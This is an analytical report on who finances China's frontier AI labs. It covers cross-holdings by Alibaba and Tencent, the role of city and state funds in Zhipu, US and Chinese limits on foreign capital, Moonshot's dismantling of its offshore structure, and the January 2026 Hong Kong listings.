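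MiniMax was already an Alibaba Cloud customer before Alibaba invested, and it pays the standard rates. Its rules require staff to check prices against at least two independent suppliers before a new deal and again every six months. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that Alibaba bought its stake to capture this business. Chen abstained when the board voted on the new ceilings, and MiniMax called a meeting of its other shareholders for 15 September to decide on them.

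These safeguards deal with price, but they don't solve the harder problem of a lab that has built its systems around one supplier and would lose months by leaving. A supplier providing several hundred million dollars of computing a year would be hard to replace quickly in China, where advanced chips are scarce. By that measure, MiniMax's dependence on Alibaba is growing even though Alibaba's percentage stake is falling.

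### Investors that build competing models

Alibaba's Qwen models and Tencent's Hy models compete for users and business customers with the labs the two companies have invested in. Both companies fund their models with profits from businesses such as online shopping and games.

Their budgets are much larger than those of the start-ups. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages about 127 billion yuan a year, more than DeepSeek raised in its record October round. Some of this capacity is for cloud customers, including MiniMax, so not all of the spending is for Qwen.

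Alibaba's adjusted operating profit fell by 84% in the first quarter of 2026, to 5.1 billion yuan, mainly because of investment in technology, fast local delivery and improvements for users. The drop of roughly 27 billion yuan (US$3.9 billion) was larger than Moonshot's whole July round, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from spending on AI. Alibaba also saw a return, reporting that its cloud revenue growth had reached 40%.

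Tencent is buying into other labs while developing its own models. Its DeepSeek stake gives it a claim on the profits of a company that might beat it. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot works the same way, and that modest early purchase became extremely valuable when K3 succeeded.

Alibaba has three interests that can conflict. As a shareholder, it wants Moonshot to be worth more. As a cloud supplier, it wants labs to buy as much computing as possible. As the owner of Qwen, it would like customers to choose Qwen over Kimi. Alibaba also competes with MiniMax, and its seat on MiniMax's board gives it an early view of MiniMax's plans. Chen works in investment, not on Qwen, and directors have a legal duty to the company whose board they sit on. But outsiders can't check what is discussed inside Alibaba.

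### Would common owners slow a race?

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor owns parts of several competitors. In theory, such an investor gains less when one of them takes business from another, because part of the gain is offset by a loss elsewhere in its portfolio. It would therefore prefer higher prices and less duplicated research. In AI, this could benefit safety, because labs under less pressure to beat each other might take more time to test their models before release, but customers would pay more.

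The effect depends on the size of the stakes. Suppose Alibaba considers a price cut for Qwen that would cost it 80 million yuan in income from existing customers but move 100 million yuan of profit from a competitor to Qwen. With no stake in the competitor, Alibaba gains 20 million. If the competitor is Moonshot and Alibaba owns 25% of it, Alibaba's share of Moonshot's profits falls by 25 million, so it loses 5 million overall and should not cut the price. If the competitor is MiniMax, the loss on an 11.36% stake is about 11 million, and the price cut is still profitable. Tencent would lose only 4 million on its stake in DeepSeek if it took the same business from that company.

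So only the Moonshot stake is large enough to change many decisions, and it would change only close ones. Alibaba also has competitors outside its portfolio. If it kept Qwen's prices high to protect Moonshot, customers could move to ByteDance, and Alibaba would lose on both Qwen and Moonshot.

Alibaba and Tencent have even less power to restrain the labs themselves. A common owner may want MiniMax to compete less fiercely with Moonshot, but Yan decides what MiniMax does, and Alibaba had under 4% of the votes. Tencent has no votes at DeepSeek. A founder whose wealth is mostly in one lab has a strong incentive to take customers from the others. A cloud supplier could in theory slow a lab down by limiting its computing, but it would lose sales by doing so.

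Cloud sales give Alibaba a reason to want a faster race among AI labs. For every US$100 that MiniMax spends at Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba receives US$100 in revenue and bears about US$11 of the cost through its shares in MiniMax. If Alibaba keeps more than US$11 after paying to run the servers, it profits from the sale even when the computing produces nothing useful for MiniMax. With a 25% stake, as it may have in Moonshot, it would need to keep more than US$25. A cloud company with small stakes in many labs can therefore profit when they all overspend.

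Events since 2024 give the common-ownership argument little support, because neither Alibaba nor Tencent seems to have held back to protect its investments. In May 2024, months after buying its Moonshot stake, Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models by 97%. In 2026 it launched Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, about a week after Moonshot published the weights of the slightly larger K3. In the same week, according to TechNode headlines, Tencent was offering its Hy3 model free for a limited time in one of its products.

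Some labs have since raised their prices for developers, Zhipu and MiniMax by June 2026 and DeepSeek in August. These increases are consistent with the common-ownership argument, but Caixin Global (2026) attributed those at Zhipu and MiniMax to strong demand and limited computing capacity. A shortage would raise prices regardless of who owned the labs. The argument will be easier to test when chips are less scarce. If prices then fall at ByteDance but stay high at Qwen and Moonshot, common ownership will look like a more plausible cause.

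Some venture funds have a clearer interest in restraint than either platform company. IDG Capital and HSG, which don't sell cloud computing or build models, have invested in both Moonshot and MiniMax. But these funds also want to sell their shares at a high price, which is harder if a lab looks less successful because it is holding back.

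## How state funds and state-owned companies invest

Some state investors own stakes in competing labs, as Alibaba and Tencent do. Beijing's city AI fund has invested in both Zhipu and Moonshot, and the telecom operator China Mobile has invested in both Moonshot and DeepSeek. City and district funds supplied most of the money in Zhipu's last private round. State-owned companies have invested far more in DeepSeek than government funds have, and China Mobile's investment alone is about four times the national AI fund's.

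### From a city budget to a lab

A government guidance fund often invests through another fund, so public money can pass through several organisations before it reaches a lab. Beijing's city guidance fund, for example, supplies 99% of the capital of the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund. Two general partners choose the AI fund's investments, one belonging to a city-owned holding company and the other to Qiming, a private venture firm. According to Zhipu's prospectus, the AI fund put 200 million yuan into Zhipu in November 2024 and another 200 million in May 2025. The fund has since invested in Moonshot, as Cheng reported in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026).

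Qiming helped to run a public fund that bought shares in Zhipu, which Qiming's own funds had partly owned since February 2023. Qiming knew Zhipu well, which is useful to a public investor, but it also stood to gain if the public fund paid a high price.

Under the Fujian provincial finance department's May 2025 rules, money for such funds can come from three budgets: the general budget, which comes mostly from taxes; a budget that relies heavily on land sales; and a budget that collects profits from state-owned companies. A government can also give the money to a state-owned company to invest. State-owned companies also set up funds with their own money, and Chongqing's city government treats these funds as a separate category in its 2026 rules.

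*2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025) reports that by mid-2024 China had more than 2,000 government investment funds managing about 4.5 trillion yuan. State-controlled and partly state-owned institutions supplied more than 80% of the money committed to Chinese private equity and venture funds, so a fund with a private manager may hold mostly public money. Among Zhipu's investors, for example, one fund run by the venture firm Legend Capital got about 70% of its money from a company controlled by the city of Xiamen, and one of Qiming's funds got 30% from a fund controlled by the city of Kunshan.

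### Local conditions, buy-backs and blame for losses

A city that puts money into a fund often wants the fund to invest locally. Suppose the city contributes 100 million yuan and sets a local investment ratio of 1.5. The fund then has to invest 150 million yuan in the city. If the AI lab it most wants to back is based elsewhere, the fund may ask the lab to open a local subsidiary. This brings the city jobs and tax revenue, but the lab might not otherwise have chosen to open an office there.

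Many investors, public and private, also ask for a buy-back clause. Suppose a city fund pays 100 million yuan for shares in Lantern and can demand its money back, with 8% simple interest a year, if Lantern hasn't listed within five years. If Lantern misses the deadline, the fund can demand 140 million yuan, probably when Lantern is short of cash.

Zhipu's investors had redemption rights of this kind. In June 2025 they agreed to give them up just before the company first applied to list. The rights would have revived if the application had failed or if Zhipu hadn't listed within 12 months, but it listed in January 2026.

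Officials have personal reasons to want such protection. Public investors are supposed to preserve the value of state assets. An official who approves a failed investment may face an inquiry, while one who approves a very successful investment earns little extra. An official worried about blame will therefore prefer a company that respected investors have already backed. 周 (2025), in *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营*, noted that the duty to preserve value conflicts with the government's wish for patient capital, and that attracting companies to a city conflicts with backing the best technology.

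### What the January 2025 rules changed

China's first national guidelines for these funds came out in January 2025. The guidelines, *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), banned governments from setting up funds to attract investment to their area. They only encouraged governments to reduce or abolish local investment ratios, so a city could still keep its ratio.

Under the guidelines, governments should accept normal investment risk and not judge a fund solely by one project or one year. The guidelines also encourage governments to protect staff from liability if the staff investigated an investment properly and followed the rules. Local authorities decide what counts as proper investigation, so a cautious official may want to see how those authorities treat the first big loss.

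The guidelines allow government departments to monitor a fund and appoint observers, but not to use administrative power to interfere in its choice of investments. This gives managers more freedom to choose companies, but governments still set the policy goals that managers have to meet, and the guidelines require Communist Party leadership throughout the management of the funds. The guidelines also forbid local governments from forcing state-owned companies or banks to contribute.

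Later rules were stricter. In December 2025, several ministries issued trial measures that require each fund to name the industries it will invest in and to choose ones that national policy encourages. A State Council document of June 2026 says counties should in principle not set up new funds, according to *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026). The document also targets investments that are called equity but work like loans, such as share purchases with a guaranteed return. This may make the strictest buy-back clauses harder to use.

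The 2025 guidelines didn't stop cities from competing for AI companies. Two months after they came out, several cities, including Zhuhai, had just invested in Zhipu, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*.

### The national AI industry fund

The National AI Industry Investment Fund has registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan and won approval on 17 January 2025. According to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*, the fund's two founders are the third phase of the state chip fund (the "Big Fund") and a private equity manager that belongs to a Shanghai state asset company.

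According to Benzinga, the fund can invest in computing power, data, algorithms and applications, and is particularly interested in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. South China Morning Post's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) reported that the fund was meant for young companies. The fund also promised more support for companies in Shenzhen.

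The fund has few known holdings. The investment database Fundable lists only the robot maker Deep Robotics, but the fund has also invested in DeepSeek, probably about 2 billion yuan over the two rounds. That is only about 3% of the fund's registered capital, but DeepSeek was not really an early-stage project.

In May 2026 Cheng relayed media reports that the Big Fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first round, but state investors supplied very little of the money. The national AI fund would have struggled to buy much influence, since its entire registered capital would have bought about 10% of DeepSeek in the October round.

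### Zhipu's state investors

Zhipu raised about 8.4 billion yuan by selling new shares before its listing. Most of the money in the early rounds came from venture firms and companies such as Meituan. Local governments began investing in large numbers in late 2024, when the company was already worth more than 10 billion yuan. In January 2025, while Zhipu was still raising its last private round, the US government put it on an export blacklist.

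The table lists eight funds backed by cities or districts, using figures from the prospectus. The dates are when each part of the round closed.

| Fund | Government behind it | Amount (million yuan) | Date | Stake at listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | December 2024 | 3.57% |
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | December 2024 | 1.88% |
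| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | December 2024 | 1.13% |
| Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | City of Beijing | 400 | November 2024 and May 2025 | 1.81% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | City of Zhuhai | 500 | May 2025 | 1.88% |
| Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | City of Hangzhou | 350 | May 2025 | 1.31% |
| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu High-tech Zone | 300 | May 2025 | 1.13% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | May 2025 | 1.88% |

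Together they invested 3.8 billion yuan, about 45% of what Zhipu raised from new shares before the listing. They supplied 82% of the last private round. These figures slightly overstate the public share, because about a third of the Tianjin fund's money came from other partners and a private firm manages it. But the table leaves out public money that reached Zhipu through venture funds. The national pension reserve, for instance, supplied 98% of a Legend Capital fund that owned 1.5% of Zhipu at the listing.

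Announced amounts don't always match those in a company's prospectus. In July 2025, two Shanghai state investors announced a 1 billion yuan investment in Zhipu (DealStreetAsia, *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*, 2025). Zhipu's prospectus lists 500 million yuan from the Pudong fund they finance. The announcement may have included money they planned to invest later.

Zhuhai's fund first lent Zhipu the money through convertible notes, 100 million yuan in January 2025 and 400 million in March, so Zhipu got the cash before the round closed. The notes became shares in May.

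Zhipu's subsidiaries suggest that some of the money came with local commitments. It has subsidiaries named after every city in the table except Beijing: Tianjin, Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai. But it also has subsidiaries in Nanjing, Shenzhen and Huangshi, whose governments aren't in the table, so a local subsidiary by itself is weak evidence of a commitment tied to funding.

The Tianjin subsidiary is stronger evidence. Zhipu set it up in October 2024, about two months before the Tianjin fund's investment closed, with registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount the fund invested. A Beijing subsidiary set up in September 2024 has registered capital of 300 million yuan, the same amount the Daxing fund invested. These matches suggest that the investors expected their money to go into local businesses, but they don't prove that a contract required it. Registered capital is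 also a promise to fund a subsidiary, and the parent company may take years to pay it in full.

Zhipu's local government shareholders also helped it win contracts with state-owned companies that wanted their own AI systems, according to The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*. For a company that sells mainly to businesses, such contracts may be worth more than the investment.

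The cities' investment has also risen in value. The eight funds paid a little over US$500 million for their combined stake of 14.6%, which would be worth more than US$9 billion at Zhipu's early September value of about US$66 billion, ignoring any shares issued since the listing. The funds can't sell until January 2027, while some state-backed investors that bought at the listing were free to sell in July but seemed in no hurry, according to 虎嗅网's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026).

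### Why "the state" is not one investor

A ministry's fund serves national policy. Nover reported in *China announces a state-backed AI fund* that in March 2025 the head of China's economic planning ministry announced a state venture capital guidance fund that was to bring in US$138 billion for advanced technology. Such a fund can benefit from a breakthrough anywhere in the country, so it makes little difference to the fund whether Zhipu hires engineers in Chengdu or Hangzhou.

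The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented Zhipu's listing as proof of the city's leading position in AI. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, owns shares in Zhipu. If Zhipu builds another research centre, its government shareholders will want it in different places.

Shanghai offers AI companies money, computing and office space together. The city's science commission (上海市科委) describes one district hub with more than 150 AI model companies, 16 computing suppliers and a group of funds worth around 100 billion yuan. StepFun, which is based in Shanghai, announced a round of more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026. Its local investors included Pudong Venture Capital, Xuhui Capital and a fund of Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment. Pudong has also backed Zhipu, a competitor of StepFun.

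China Mobile's interests are closer to Alibaba's. It sells cloud computing and has hundreds of millions of phone customers. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that China Mobile could build Kimi into its telecom services and give Moonshot a more reliable supply of computing power. The central government controls China Mobile and can ask it to support industrial policy, but the company can also profit from the partnership in ways that a city fund can't.

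These aims can conflict when several state investors back the same lab. China Mobile may want Moonshot to run on its cloud. The Beijing fund wants Moonshot to grow in Beijing, while another investor, a fund linked to Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group, would prefer Shanghai.

### Do companies want government investors?

Two economic studies help explain who accepts state money and what happens next. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran a field experiment with Chinese venture and private equity firms and the investors that supply their money. Participants, who together managed nearly US$1 trillion, rated invented profiles of possible partners. The researchers randomly varied the partners' characteristics, including whether they had government ties. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because their ratings would help match them with real partners.

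The average fund manager disliked investors with government ties. This dislike was strongest among the best-performing firms and absent among state-owned ones. Further surveys suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions.

The experiment tested how fund managers choose investors, so it is only indirect evidence about AI labs. Labs have other reasons to accept state money, since a state shareholder can help them find computing power or government customers. DeepSeek still fits the pattern, as it had enough willing investors to take money from state-owned companies in October without giving them voting rights. Zhipu had less freedom to refuse, because it took most of its state money in a period when it lost access to US technology.

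*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares government and private venture investments in China between 2000 and 2023. Over that period government funds made more than 20,000 investments, worth about US$184 billion, in about 9,600 AI companies. They spread their money over more of the country than private funds did. They chose companies that looked weaker at the time, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors often followed government funds into a company, especially when its home-town government had invested directly.

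Government money may not have caused the faster growth. Companies that start small have more room to grow, and officials may know things about local companies that outsiders don't. Government customers may also have helped.

At the frontier labs, state investors usually bought shares after private investors had. Moonshot's first venture investors arrived about three years before the Beijing fund and China Mobile. Private investors had funded Zhipu's early models before most of the city funds invested. The finding that private money follows government money therefore describes small, little-known companies better than it describes these labs.

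### Does state ownership bring state control?

The eight local funds don't own enough of Zhipu to control it. At the listing, they held a combined 14.6%, about half the roughly 30% held by the founders and their holding companies. Even if all eight governments voted together, they would fall well short of the one-third needed to block the most important decisions.

Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's listed company, named nine directors in December 2025. Three were executives, three were independent, one was a co-founder and one came from Legend Capital. Even if the ninth, Wang Meng, represented a state investor, that would be only one of nine seats. Earlier investors had special rights, including the rights to receive information and nominate directors, until the company listed.

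A state investor can get more power from a special management share, a small stake with extra rights. ByteDance is the best-known example among China's leading AI developers. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary ran ByteDance's domestic apps. Nobody has shown that the director has influenced ByteDance's AI models. There appears to be no public record of a similar share at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax.

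Regulators can direct a lab without owning any of it. New rules on AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, ban MiniMax and its competitors from offering virtual partners to children, according to 虎嗅网. The government also made Moonshot move its legal home before listing.

Chinese chips are a useful test of whether state ownership influences labs, because the government and some state investors have promoted them. US export controls and official encouragement are more likely explanations for DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei's Ascend chips than state ownership. Wang gave the move as an example of how state capital could reduce dependence on foreign technology, but Cheng's article appeared in May 2026, before DeepSeek had taken any state investment.

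State shareholders may still influence labs in less visible ways. A city fund can ask for information, introduce a lab to state-owned customers or warn its founder that officials are unhappy. A lab that relies on those customers has reason to listen, even if the fund owns only 2%. But the city could apply similar pressure without owning shares, since it may control permits, land and some contracts.

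## Limits on foreign investors and offshore structures

Moonshot spent much of 2026 replacing its parent company in the Cayman Islands with one in mainland China, because Chinese regulators were unlikely to clear its Hong Kong listing otherwise. Foreign venture funds had invested in Chinese start-ups through such offshore parents for more than twenty years. The US government has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, so American investors now face limits from both governments.

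### How dollar funds invested and cashed out

A dollar fund raises money in US dollars and has to repay its backers in dollars. Its managers may work in Beijing or Hong Kong, and its backers needn't be American. Dollar funds usually invested in a Chinese start-up by buying preferred shares in a Cayman Islands company, where the founders also held their shares. That company owned a Hong Kong company, which owned the mainland business. The law firm Han Kun describes this arrangement, called a red-chip structure, in *回归之路系列（二）* (2020).

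Foreigners may own no more than 50% of most value-added telecom businesses, a category that covers many online services, and no part of most internet culture businesses, according to the listing filing of Soulgate, which runs a social app. Internet companies in these fields therefore used a variable interest entity (VIE), a Chinese company that holds the licences and belongs on paper to Chinese citizens, usually the founders. Contracts give the Cayman group control of the VIE and a right to its profits.

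Moonshot used a variable interest entity (VIE) structure, in which the offshore parent and the domestic company can have different shareholders. Yang Zhilin controls 79% of the domestic company, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). Alibaba invested in the offshore parent and had bought about 36% of it by early 2024.

A fund hoped to cash out when the Cayman parent listed in New York or Hong Kong. It could then sell its shares for US or Hong Kong dollars and pay its backers without going through the mainland's currency controls. It could also cash out if a foreign company bought the Cayman parent outright. Founders liked the structure because it made it easier to give themselves extra votes and to give their staff share options. But investors in a VIE held contractual claims rather than a stake in the Chinese business, which worried some US senators.

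### What the US rules ban

The US Treasury's outbound-investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025, about 17 months after President Biden ordered it. It covers Americans, US companies and the foreign companies they control. The rule bans some AI investments and requires investors to report others, depending on the AI's purpose and the computing power used to train it (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules*, 2026).

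US investors may not put money into a Chinese company that develops AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or one that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations (10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences such as DNA). Below those limits, they must report a deal if training the model takes more than 10²³ calculations, or if the company intends the model for cybersecurity or for controlling robots.

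Suppose Lantern trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), using 40 billion parameters to process each one. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3.6 × 10²⁴. An American fund could invest but would have to report the investment. If Lantern doubled both the parameters and the data, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵, and the investment would be illegal.

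Americans may still buy shares that already trade on a stock exchange, including Hong Kong's, and they don't have to sell stakes they bought before 2025. Investors reported about 100 deals in AI and semiconductors in the rule's first 21 months, or about five a month, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). This count leaves out deals that investors abandoned because of the rule.

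Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act extended the restrictions to more technologies and to countries including Russia and Iran. However, the 2025 rule stays in force until Treasury replaces it, which it must do by 13 March 2027, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

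Treasury proposed the replacement on 22 October 2026 and gave the public until 7 December to comment. The new rule would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, however little computing they use. Treasury dropped the computing limits because the technology is changing too fast for one number to identify advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reported that the ban would apply only to investments above US$50,000 and would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases.

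The COINS Act covers companies whose principal place of business is in China, even if they are registered offshore, according to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*. Companies that actually leave China are harder to classify. The US venture firm Benchmark invested in the AI start-up Manus, which moved from China to Singapore, and the US Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing the deal. Rhodium Group expects the proposed rule's wider definition of a Chinese company to prevent a repeat.

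### What the Entity List does to Zhipu

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025. Suppliers now need a licence to send Zhipu any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, including advanced chips. The listing doesn't stop Zhipu from selling its models abroad or raising money in Hong Kong, and doesn't by itself ban anyone from buying its shares.

Under Treasury's rule, a deal that an investor would otherwise only have to report is illegal if the target is on the Entity List. An American venture fund therefore couldn't have joined the later stages of Zhipu's last private round, even if Zhipu's models had been well under the computing limit, though it can now buy Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong exchange. City and district funds supplied most of that round, but the Entity List can't be the only reason, because they had begun investing in large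 numbers before the US added Zhipu to it.

### What China required of Moonshot

In spring 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), told Moonshot and StepFun to get government approval before accepting US capital. It told ByteDance to do the same before any share sale involving American investors, according to Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg. Meta's US$2 billion purchase of Manus prompted the guidance, according to The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money*. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no Chinese official had confirmed the guidance. It's unclear whether a Chinese-run fund with American backers counts as US capital.

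Separately, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) confirmed in March that it had told some companies to give up their red-chip structures, which use offshore parents, before listing. It said some of these companies had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks", according to Macau Daily Times' *Beijing tightens the IPO gate to Hong Kong*. The NDRC was also concerned about weak oversight of how the companies spent the money they raised, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026).

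The CSRC denied that it had banned offshore structures, but it now clears very few companies that use them. In 2025, 29 of the 131 companies it cleared to list in Hong Kong had an offshore parent. In the first half of 2026, only 2 of 88 did, according to 王, 张 and colleagues (2026) in *2026年上半年境内企业赴境外上市小结*. They add that a State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, gives the CSRC a firmer legal basis for questioning how a company built its offshore structure.

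MiniMax had already listed in January with a Cayman parent. Moonshot tried to get an exemption for its VIE, but by May its chances looked slim, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). That month it told shareholders by email that it would begin dismantling the structure.

### How a company moves its ownership to the mainland

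Moonshot hasn't published its plan, but such restructurings usually follow similar steps. Suppose Lantern's founder owns 60% of a Cayman parent and a dollar fund owns the other 40%. On paper, the founder also owns all of the mainland company.

1. The shareholders approve the plan and agree on new rights to replace those in their old contracts.
2. The mainland company issues shares to the fund until the fund owns 40% of it. This makes it a joint venture with a foreign shareholder.
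3. The Cayman parent buys back the fund's old shares and ends the contracts that gave it control of the mainland company.
4. The mainland company takes over any patents and foreign subsidiaries that belonged to the Cayman group, and sets up a new share plan for staff.
5. The mainland company converts into a joint-stock company, the legal form it needs for a listing, and the Cayman parent closes or becomes dormant.

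The fund may owe tax on the swap even though it sells nothing to an outsider. Suppose it paid US$10 million for shares that are now worth US$40 million. The Cayman parent pays it US$40 million for them, and the fund spends the same amount on the new shares. The fund has no extra cash but may owe 10% tax on its US$30 million gain. If the Cayman parent has already spent its money on the mainland business, Lantern also needs a short-term loan to start the payments. Caixin estimates that unwinding a VIE delays a listing by six to twelve months, and that founders may owe 20% income tax.

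Lantern would have to register its new owners and the money they bring in with the mainland authorities. It would then need clearance from the CSRC and approval from the Hong Kong exchange. For companies listing directly from the mainland, the median wait for CSRC clearance was 187 days in the first half of 2026, up from about 161 in 2025. Moonshot filed in early September. If its wait began then and lasted 187 days, it would end around 9 March 2027, near the end of the quarter in which it hopes to list.

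Moonshot filed before finishing the restructuring. In mid-November it was still deactivating the Cayman company and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sacra.

CnTechPost reports that Moonshot planned a joint venture so that dollar funds could keep their investments. The funds may still find it harder to cash out. Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities Futures Professional Association told Reuters (via Khaleej Times) that investors in such companies face strict currency controls and must wait 12 months after a listing before selling.

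The 50% limit on foreign ownership could also be a problem. Contracts kept foreign investors outside that limit, but direct shares in a licensed company count towards it. A pilot scheme under a 2024 notice from China's industry ministry lifts the limit for some telecom services in Beijing, where Moonshot is based. Caixin describes generative AI as a grey area, so the share of Moonshot that foreigners may own probably depends on which licences the company needs.

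The move also makes it easier for state investors to invest. A mainland fund has to follow China's rules on investing abroad if it invests in a Cayman company, but not if it buys shares in a mainland company. Caixin cites this as a benefit for StepFun, which has many state-owned backers and converted its main business into a mainland joint-stock company in April.

### Which foreign investors remain

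Moonshot has the most documented dollar investors. CnTechPost names the venture firms 5Y, IDG, HSG, Capital Today and ZhenFund, as well as Alibaba and Tencent. IDG and HSG also invested in MiniMax before it listed, though they may have sold some shares since.

DeepSeek's main outside investors are Chinese, as were Zhipu's largest documented backers before its listing. Foreign investors can own part of these labs indirectly through backers such as Tencent, JD.com and Alibaba, which are Cayman-registered companies with many foreign shareholders. Foreign investors can also buy Zhipu and MiniMax shares in Hong Kong.

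### Did rules or weak exits drive dollar funds away?

One explanation for the shift to domestic money is that the US and Chinese governments closed off American investment. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) argues that the US rule and China's approval requirement have roughly the same effect. Another explanation is that dollar funds had already pulled back because they couldn't sell their stakes at a good price.

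The table combines figures from the data company PitchBook, relayed by Lazarus, with listing counts from 王 and colleagues.

| Year | Investment in Chinese AI companies | Chinese companies listing in the US | Average raised in a Hong Kong listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | US$23.3bn | – | – |
| 2024 | About US$10–11bn | 36 | HK$767m |
| 2025 | About US$10–11bn | 25 | HK$2,094m |
| First half of 2026 | – | 1 | HK$2,372m |

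Investment had fallen by more than half before the US rule took effect, which supports the second explanation. But these totals combine dollars and yuan, so they don't show how much of the fall came from dollar funds. Rising interest rates also reduced venture investment worldwide after 2021.

Government restrictions and poor exits are hard to separate as causes, because government action made some exits worse. China began requiring offshore companies to get its approval for listings in March 2023, and Biden announced the US restrictions that August. A fund with a ten-year life had reason to hold back from investing as soon as it expected such rules.

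Companies listing in Hong Kong raised US$37 billion in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, which should have made weak exits less of a deterrent to investors. Yet investment in Chinese AI companies stayed at about US$10–11 billion that year. Funds may need longer to respond, but dollar investors were still interested in the best labs. Moonshot had raised more than US$2.2 billion through its offshore parent by April 2026, and the NDRC would have had little reason to restrict US capital if no American investor wanted to invest.

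Weak exits therefore probably explain much of the decline up to 2024, while government rules better explain why American investors have played such a small part in the labs' latest private rounds. Neither fully explains the growth in domestic money. State-linked investors went from fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, and DeepSeek had enough willing Chinese investors to raise about twice what it had sought in its October round.

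## What listing in Hong Kong and Shanghai changes

Moonshot is restructuring its ownership so that it can list in Hong Kong, as Zhipu and MiniMax did in January 2026. Those two companies have since raised far more by selling new shares and bonds than they raised in their listings. They also have to publish figures that DeepSeek and Moonshot can keep private, and they depend on share prices that have swung sharply. Zhipu sold new shares at HK$1,588 in July and HK$714 in September, and its shares traded at HK$323.60 on 20 November.

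### Listing without profits

Hong Kong normally expects a company to have made profits, or to have large revenue, before it lists. Zhipu couldn't pass those tests, so it used Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which admits technology companies based on their expected market value, research spending and backing from experienced investors. MiniMax also used Chapter 18C, as a "pre-commercial company", a category for businesses with very low sales, according to its *Global Offering*.

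To raise money by listing, a company has to tell investors how fast it is using up cash, how much it depends on its largest customers and what it will do with the money. Zhipu disclosed that it was using about 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025 and spending more than eight yuan on research and development for every yuan of revenue. Once listed, a company has to report its results twice a year, file its share count every month and announce large deals with its main shareholders, but it doesn't have to publish a figure for safety spending.

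Reported losses can be misleading. MiniMax lost US$1.87 billion in 2025, but only US$250 million after adjustments, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元*. Most of the gap probably comes from its early investors' preferred shares. Accounting rules often treat such shares as debt because their owners may be able to demand repayment. When the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows and the company records a loss without spending any cash. These losses stop after a listing, when the preferred shares become ordinary shares.

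### The January 2026 listings

The table takes Zhipu's figures from 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) and MiniMax's 2025 results from 刘.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Money raised, before costs | HK$4.3bn | About HK$5.5bn |
| Revenue in 2025 | 724 million yuan | US$79 million |
| Net loss in 2025 | 4.72 billion yuan | US$1.87 billion |

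Sources differ on how much MiniMax raised. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reported expected net proceeds of about HK$3.8 billion, based on an offer of 25.4 million shares. The headline of *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (Lei Diwang, 2026) gives 5.5 billion, apparently in Hong Kong dollars, although the English version says yuan. The higher figure fits the share count, which rose from 280.1 million before the listing to about 313.6 million afterwards. At HK$165 each, those 33.5 million new shares come to HK$5.5 billion. MiniMax presumably used options to sell more shares than it first offered, as companies often do when demand is strong.

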